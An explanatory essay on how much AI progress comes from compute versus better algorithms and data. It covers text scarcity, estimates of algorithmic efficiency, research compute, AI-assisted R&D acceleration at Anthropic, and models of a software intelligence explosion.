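The two papers are compatible. A rare skill barely affects average loss, so a small model can nearly match a larger model's loss and still lack the skill. However, the small developer in the Gundlach model can afford a larger model each year, so its models may gain the skill later. Huang and colleagues note that small models are often capable of the tasks they fail to learn, and developers can teach them afterwards. A small budget can therefore buy excellent performance on a few chosen tasks more easily than it can buy a model that is good at everything.

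### Running out of text

Halving the reducible loss takes more compute and about seven times as much text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could use about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by people. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters using 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 800 times the compute of the example run. The example run is about as large as Llama 3's in 2024, so if training compute grew fivefold a year from there, developers would exhaust the supply around 2028. Those who train smaller models on more tokens would run out sooner.

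One solution is to reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes through a dataset were almost as good as an equal amount of new text, but that further repetition eventually became worthless. If that holds at larger scales, four passes would support 16 times as much training compute. If training compute grows fivefold each year, that postpones the problem by less than two years.

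Developers can also use models to write training text. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, so a developer who used a model of the same size to write all its training text would need a third more compute in total. Making the text worth learning from is harder. A model cannot supply facts it does not have, and it may repeat its own mistakes. The method is most promising where software can check the output. For example, a developer can generate a million solutions to programming problems, run them, and keep only those that work. More compute then produces more training data, but this does little for subjects such as history, where no program can check whether an account is true.

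In early 2025, many people thought shortages had already begun to slow progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cited reports that leading companies were struggling to improve their models through larger pretraining runs, and it cited researchers who blamed the limited supply of good text. The losses of OpenAI's models fit that explanation for a while. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, except for GPT-4.5, they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

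Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the change comes only from how OpenAI measured loss, and the company had only a small amount of code that its models had not trained on. He doubts that this explains the change, and the loss of Anthropic's models also fell faster in 2026.

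The shortage of text has therefore not stopped pretraining from improving. But Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI plotted its losses by date, and he would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that chart, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better data and algorithms.

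## How much progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who expects to have the same computers next year can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge, such as rules about which chess positions are strong. This helps at first, but computers soon become much faster, and a program that can use the extra speed overtakes the one full of rules. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program and make it less able to benefit from more compute.

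He gives four main examples. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, Go programs that combined search with learning from self-play beat those built around human knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

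### Somebody had to invent the general methods

The main reply to Sutton is that people had to invent search and learning methods, and that extra compute is of little use without them. In Banko and Brill's experiments on confusable words, the simplest program performed worst once every program had a billion words to learn from. It used only part of each sentence, and more hardware would not have changed that. AlexNet depended on convolution, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and people chose that design because of what they knew about images.

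Sutton's essay is compatible with progress from better algorithms. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, and he recognises that researchers had to find a way to use extra computation before it could help them. He argues that they should look for general methods that make good use of compute. The transformer is such a method, so its success over its predecessors supports his argument. A finding that algorithms produced half of AI's progress would refute him only if most of those algorithms worked by building in human knowledge.

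The reply is stronger against the cruder claim that AI improved only because computers did. To test that claim, researchers need a way to compare a better algorithm with a bigger computer.

### Effective compute

Suppose the old way of training a model takes 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new way takes only 2.5 × 10^23. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because a developer using the old method would need four times as much compute to match it. Researchers combine such gains with the actual amount of compute:

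effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer who uses the new method with 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is the amount the old method would need to reach the same performance.

Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to counting doublings. If training compute grows fivefold in a year, that is 2.32 doublings. If efficiency grows threefold, that is another 1.58. Effective compute has then grown 15-fold, or 3.91 doublings, and algorithms account for 1.58/3.91, or 41%, of the growth. The general formula is

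algorithms' share = log(efficiency growth) / [log(compute growth) + log(efficiency growth)].

With training compute growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, the published estimates of efficiency growth lead to quite different shares:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 41% |
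| 6 times | 30 times | 53% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 63% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 72% |

The share of progress attributed to algorithms also depends on how fast compute grows. If efficiency triples while training compute stays the same, that share is 100%, even though algorithms have improved no faster than in the top row. A high share can therefore mean that algorithms are improving quickly or that training runs have stopped growing.

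### Estimates from past models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of algorithmic progress in 2020, using image recognition. They found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period. The result is easy to interpret because the target stayed fixed, but it describes only the fall in compute needed to do what AlexNet could already do.

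The standard estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical formula to results from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months, for a total gain of roughly 22,000-fold. Compute rose about ten millionfold, so algorithms account for 38% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

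Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of loss. The difficulty with tests is that models soon score close to 100%, and old and new models often have no test in common. The researchers therefore gave every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chose the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula is

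score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

WinoGrande is the reference benchmark, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83%. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so its predicted score is 93%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 would score 50%. If enough models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

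Ho and colleagues used this scale to estimate that efficiency grew about sixfold a year. The estimate depends partly on which skills the benchmarks test, because a single number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

### How fast can others catch up?

The highest of the widely discussed estimates is that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the stages after pretraining. It fits a line through the models that each reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model.

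On the online forum LessWrong, where a version of the post appeared, a critic objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute as the best methods require. A year later, the best methods are three times as efficient, so a careful developer can match that model with one-thirtieth of the compute. The catch-up rate is then 30-fold, although the best methods have improved only threefold. The critic expected that without those two models, the calculation would agree with earlier work.

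The catch-up rate is still useful for estimating how soon a competitor with less compute could match today's models, but much less useful for estimating how much of the progress at the frontier came from compute and how much from better algorithms.

Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, can also make catching up appear to take less compute than it did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the earlier model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. But BERT had to be trained first. Counting only the small model's training run makes part of what the larger run contributed look like algorithmic progress.

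### How reliable are these estimates?

In the same review, Ho found published estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess for all of training, including the stages after pretraining, was about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that range implies that algorithms account for 30% to 71% of the progress.

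The estimates vary so much mainly because there is little data. Developers often keep secret how much compute they use, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Some researchers have drawn trend lines through only a handful of models, one of which implied a 30,000-fold improvement each year.

The more elaborate statistical methods have a different weakness. One of Ho's papers assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date, but the companies with the most compute may also have the best researchers. A formula that treats all developers alike can then attribute gains from better algorithms to compute, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress might be as little as a ninth of Ho's estimate.

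Comparing two models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI calculates that this implies an improvement of two- to fivefold a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one exam, but training compute cannot explain the difference in scores.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the measure used. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026, but the pace of improvement in their capabilities has not increased as much. An estimate for that period based on loss would therefore be much higher than one based on benchmarks.

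### Better data counts as a better algorithm

Ho was also suspicious of the high estimates because GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, are both transformers with many similarities. Improvement of tenfold a year would have made training nearly a million times as efficient over that period. He suspected that much of the gain came from better training data, which most estimates count as algorithmic progress because it lowers the compute needed for a given result.

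Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text came from a much larger crawl, filtered by software trained to pick out pages that improve a model. They trained small models with various combinations of recipe and text and gave them ten fairly easy tests.

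Switching only the text to the 2025 version was as good as having 12 times the compute, and switching only the recipe was as good as having 3.7 times. When Patel and Han measured the two changes together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied. A developer who already has one improvement apparently gets less from the other, at least on these tests.

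The largest of these training runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Patel and Han think that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering can harm a large model if it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times.

They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many design changes are meant to prevent these problems. An improvement that lets a developer train on 100,000 chips instead of 1,000 might bring no gain in a small experiment. This is good evidence for the reply to Sutton, because the extra chips would have been useless without the improvement.

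### Testing the algorithms one by one

If efficiency really rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, it should be possible to say which inventions were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find them by experiment. (Hans Gundlach also led the work on whether small budgets will catch up.)

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the method for updating parameters, the formula for the network's units and the way the model represents word order. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

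Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7. When the researchers combined the changes, the gain was only 7.9. They then included estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gave about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

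Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions help much more in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the usual neural network for text before the transformer. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, whereas a transformer can look directly at all the earlier tokens when it processes each new one.

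The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. When the researchers extended the trend to the larger training runs of 2017, the factor was about 77. But a transformer with older components fell behind a modern one by roughly the same factor at every size.

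They identified one more change whose benefit depends on scale, the correction of Kaplan's 2020 advice on how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. The old advice was nearly right for the small models Kaplan and colleagues had based it on, but it wasted more and more compute as models grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests this is one reason nobody corrected the mistake until 2022.

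For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains since the LSTM were:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000. Better data might explain part of the difference. The researchers left it out of this calculation because the estimates were too uncertain.

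### How far can small experiments reach?

The weakness of this study is that its models were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, half as many as AlexNet and about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs. To get the figure of 352, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their trend lines to training runs roughly 100,000 times as large as those they had measured.

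Over that distance, a small error in the slope of a line becomes a large error in the estimate. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, keeping the lines fixed at the small end of their experiments, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder check gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes produced most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than any estimate of the total.

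Very small models may also behave differently. In these experiments, a hundredfold increase in compute removed only 35% of a transformer's reducible loss, while in the formulas fitted to DeepMind's larger models, a tenfold increase removes about a third. Different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens may explain some of this difference. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

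The basic finding is still plausible. The gap between the two designs widened within the range the researchers measured, so seeing it required no extrapolation, and others had found the same in speech models. The finding also fits Sutton's argument well, since the most valuable invention in the study was a general method that gets more out of extra compute.

### Why the credit does not divide neatly

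If an algorithm is worth more at larger scales, there is no single correct way to split the credit between it and compute. For example, a new design might multiply effective compute by 8 in a run of 10^16 FLOP and by 350 in a run of 10^22 FLOP, roughly in line with the estimates above. A developer who moves from the old design at 10^16 FLOP to the new one at 10^22 FLOP increases effective compute by a factor of 350 million, which is a millionfold increase in physical compute multiplied by a factor of 350 from the design.

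If the developer adopts the new design before increasing compute, the design brings an eightfold gain and the added compute brings the rest of the improvement. Algorithms then get 11% of the credit on a log scale. If compute increases first, the design brings a 350-fold gain, and algorithms get 30%. The starting and end points are the same in both cases. The design's gain differs by a factor of 44 because that part of the improvement requires both the new design and the added compute.

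The choice of comparison can also make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which their advantage stays at a factor of 2. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the researchers state the older method and the size of the training run.

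This is less of a problem over short periods. In a made-up example from Davidson, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the company would calculate an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger run, it could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that one, the gain is 2.5. The example illustrates why Davidson expects the distortion to be small when a company measures progress every few months. Over a decade in which compute grew ten millionfold, it could be enormous.

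Small developers may have gained much less from new algorithms than the headline figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in total for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 32-fold in a decade, so better chips may have mattered more than better algorithms for a researcher with a single cheap GPU.

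Compute also influences which algorithms people discover. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model AI progress with investment in compute speeding up algorithmic progress. In such a model, slower compute growth would reduce AI progress by more than compute's share of past progress suggests, because algorithms would also improve more slowly.

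### Anthropic's training runs in 2026

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had caused most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. As evidence, he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable models at the time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

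A training run of 10^26 FLOP is small only by 2026 standards. It is about three times as large as the 100-day run in the earlier example, which was comparable to Llama 3's training run in 2024. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since then, they would have reached about 9 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than about a ninth of that.

The limit includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and he suspected that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. He also thought that one of the smaller models might have learned partly from Mythos. If so, counting only its own training run would understate the compute behind it, as with DistilBERT. Anthropic has not published enough detail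 to settle the matter.

Kaplan's statement is consistent with the table of shares. If a company's training runs hardly grow while its models improve, better methods and data must account for nearly all the progress, however fast or slowly they improve. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of overall progress at perhaps 60% or 80%. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 60% share requires efficiency to grow 11-fold a year, which is close to Ho's best guess, and an 80% share requires 625-fold growth. If compute only doubled each year, an 80% share would require 16-fold growth in efficiency.

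Much of the recent improvement came after pretraining. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as it did for the best of these models overall. Not all of that improvement came from algorithms, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use compute. Ho and a co-author estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a considerably higher cost per answer.

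Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, rather than a stream of new inventions, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. Their study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, while Kaplan was writing about recent years. Both accounts can be right if developers first spent years getting more out of the transformer by enlarging it, and then found better data and training methods that improved models without much larger runs. Ho wrote that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation.

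Anthropic's figures are evidence against a stronger reading of the study, that algorithmic progress will stall as soon as training runs stop growing. But they do not show that the new methods would work as well for a small developer. A run of 10^26 FLOP is nearly 8,000 times as large as the 2023 run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their gains, and methods that work at that size might achieve little on a university's cluster.

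Anthropic's supply of compute also grew while it made this progress. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money paid both for answering customers' questions and for experiments in which researchers looked for better algorithms.

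## How compute feeds the search for better algorithms

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model or its training will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare the results. If the change helps small models, they try it on larger ones. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas with 10^21 FLOP each, the best ten with 10^23 each and the best two with 10^25 each. The three rounds take 10^23, 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the last two experiments use about 95% of the compute.

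Skipping the large tests would save a lot of compute, but results from small models may not hold for large ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with the size of the training run. A company that tested only small models might drop a design like the transformer, or adopt one whose benefit disappears at full size.

### How much compute goes on research

Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments rather than for the final training run of a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development (R&D). Final training runs of released models were only a minority of that $5 billion.

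Anthropic seems to have a similar pattern. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

The R&D figure includes final training runs, but a rough calculation suggests that many of them were a small part of it. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, and half of Anthropic's bill would pay for more than 30 such runs. According to Kaplan's statement of December 2026, Anthropic trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. The largest models may have cost much more.

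In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers regularly disclose how they allocate compute. Its own snapshot covered 13–20 July, when AI-driven research used about 12% of R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates experiments from final training runs.

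### How much compute past inventions needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to measure the compute behind individual inventions. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s).

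| Invention | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Chip speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splitting words into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Network design | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Saving memory when training on many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeding up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

By this count, a single modern chip at 40% utilisation could repeat all the transformer experiments in about 28 hours. ZeRO needed many chips but hardly any training, and is one of nine inventions that used negligible compute. Some of the nine used so little because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. The trained model would come out the same, so researchers can check these inventions with a few steps on a large cluster.

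Among the other inventions, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the combined speed of the chips running them grew about 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

Barnett also found that restricting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the inventions. He concludes that such limits alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. If the trends continue, though, a typical invention in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and those that require training will typically need 10^24 FLOP.

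Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each invention, which leaves out most of the search, including unpublished failures and most later tests at larger scale. If the company in the example above published only the first test of one successful idea, he would record 10^21 FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of what the company used. On the other hand, researchers short of compute might have found ways to test the same ideas with less of it. The study shows that people can invent important methods with little compute, but it is much weaker evidence about how much a company needs to find out which inventions to use in its next big model.

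### Can more research labour replace compute?

A skilled researcher can save compute by choosing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple model of this trade-off in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the staff work. If AI lets everyone at a company do everything four times as fast and research compute stays the same, algorithmic progress is about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). Quadrupling only the compute makes it 1.9 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast.

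Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so fourfold labour would speed up AI progress as a whole by a factor of about 1.75. He is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible either way round, which would mean fourfold labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.6.

The formula also implies that enough labour could produce any rate of progress on a fixed cluster. Critics doubt this, because even brilliant researchers eventually have to wait for results. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1, but if the true value is lower, a fixed amount of compute caps progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that AI research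 may have such a cap. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but a study of American manufacturing had put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7.

A version of the formula with roughly that elasticity is

rate = (0.55 × labour^(−0.4) + 0.45 × compute^(−0.4))^(−2.5),

where labour and compute both start at 1. If compute stays at 1, the two formulas give these speedups:

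| Increase in labour | Greenblatt's formula | Elasticity of about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 30 times | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.4 |

The formulas give nearly the same result for a fourfold increase, so data from companies where AI has given researchers only a modest boost may not show which one is right. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

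Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model implied that labour can easily replace compute. But in a second model, where they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, the estimate implied that labour is a very poor substitute.

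The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. If a useful test needs a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, and the largest runs grow as fast as a company's total compute, the company can't run more tests as its compute grows. If researchers can instead learn what they need from models of a fixed size, every new chip lets them test more ideas.

### Who gets the credit for Anthropic's acceleration?

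The same question came up in an argument about why Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks its researchers spent at the company between August and October 2026, studying internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited about 80% of it to help from AI.

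The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy takes the cause of faster AI progress into account. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI is doing the research and not because compute or other inputs are growing faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company said it might do so imminently.

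In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) replied that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but not research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. Suppose AI doubles research labour and the company also doubles research compute. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46 and the extra compute by a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. If these two causes together account for METR's 80%, AI is responsible for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%.

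Some of Anthropic's staff described their work in a way that fits this account. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another said that ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks. Both quotations are from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. It also gives Tadepalli's main caveat, that extra compute may become more expensive as a company uses more of it. The company would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its compute.

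Tadepalli argues well about what a sensible company would do, but does not measure what Anthropic did. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, according to You, and that steady growth was already part of the earlier pace. Research compute could explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before or researchers used it better.

The two sides may also disagree less than the gap between their percentages implies. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had produced more experiments to run, METR could reasonably credit the whole gain to AI. Tadepalli's division would still matter to a regulator who wanted to slow progress, because restricting research compute could remove part of the gain even if AI had made that gain possible.

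### What happens if compute grows more slowly

A forecast needs some assumption about this division. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker took one extreme in their 2025 paper by leaving labour out of the main model altogether. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Their model has two parts:

- growth in time horizon = *k* × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)
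- growth in algorithmic efficiency = *m* × growth in experimental compute

The second part assumes that improvements get harder to find, so a company needs more and more experiments to keep making the same percentage gains. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to that rate. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled every seven months. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would double half as often, and the time horizon would take 14 months to double.

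Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–30 rate, and that chips would keep improving per dollar at their past rate. Under these assumptions, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% seven years later than the old trend suggests. The second delay is longer because AI reaches the harder target later, after more years of slow growth.

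The researchers checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the model requires, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Part of the levelling off disappeared when the researchers corrected for how the developers had divided compute between parameters and training text. They did not consider this evidence decisive because it came from only two families.

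Developments in 2026 make 2033 look late. If AI is already doing useful research, as METR found, labour can grow quickly even when compute does not, but in the model this makes no difference. The compute slowdown may also come later than OpenAI's figures implied. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and suggests that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth. A slowdown would still delay progress under Greenblatt's formula, though by less than in a model where compute is the only input.

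### Could progress accelerate without more compute?

Some researchers expect that AI will eventually improve its own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a ratio:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency. More efficient AI supplies more research effort, so progress speeds up. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI researchers' ability, and progress slows down.

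Inventions that work best at large scale could make *r* look too high. Researchers estimate *r* from years when training runs were growing, so they credit algorithms with gains that would have been smaller with fixed compute. Davidson accepts this objection but expects the correction to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months.

In Davidson's made-up example from the previous section, removing the effect of a larger run reduced the yearly efficiency gain from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That is a reduction of about a quarter on the log scale that *r* uses. It would lower an *r* estimate of 1.5 to 1.1, which is still enough for an explosion, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, which is not. Even a modest correction could therefore matter if *r* is close to 1. Davidson wants companies to publish how well their newest methods work with the previous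 year's compute, which would replace the invented numbers with real ones.

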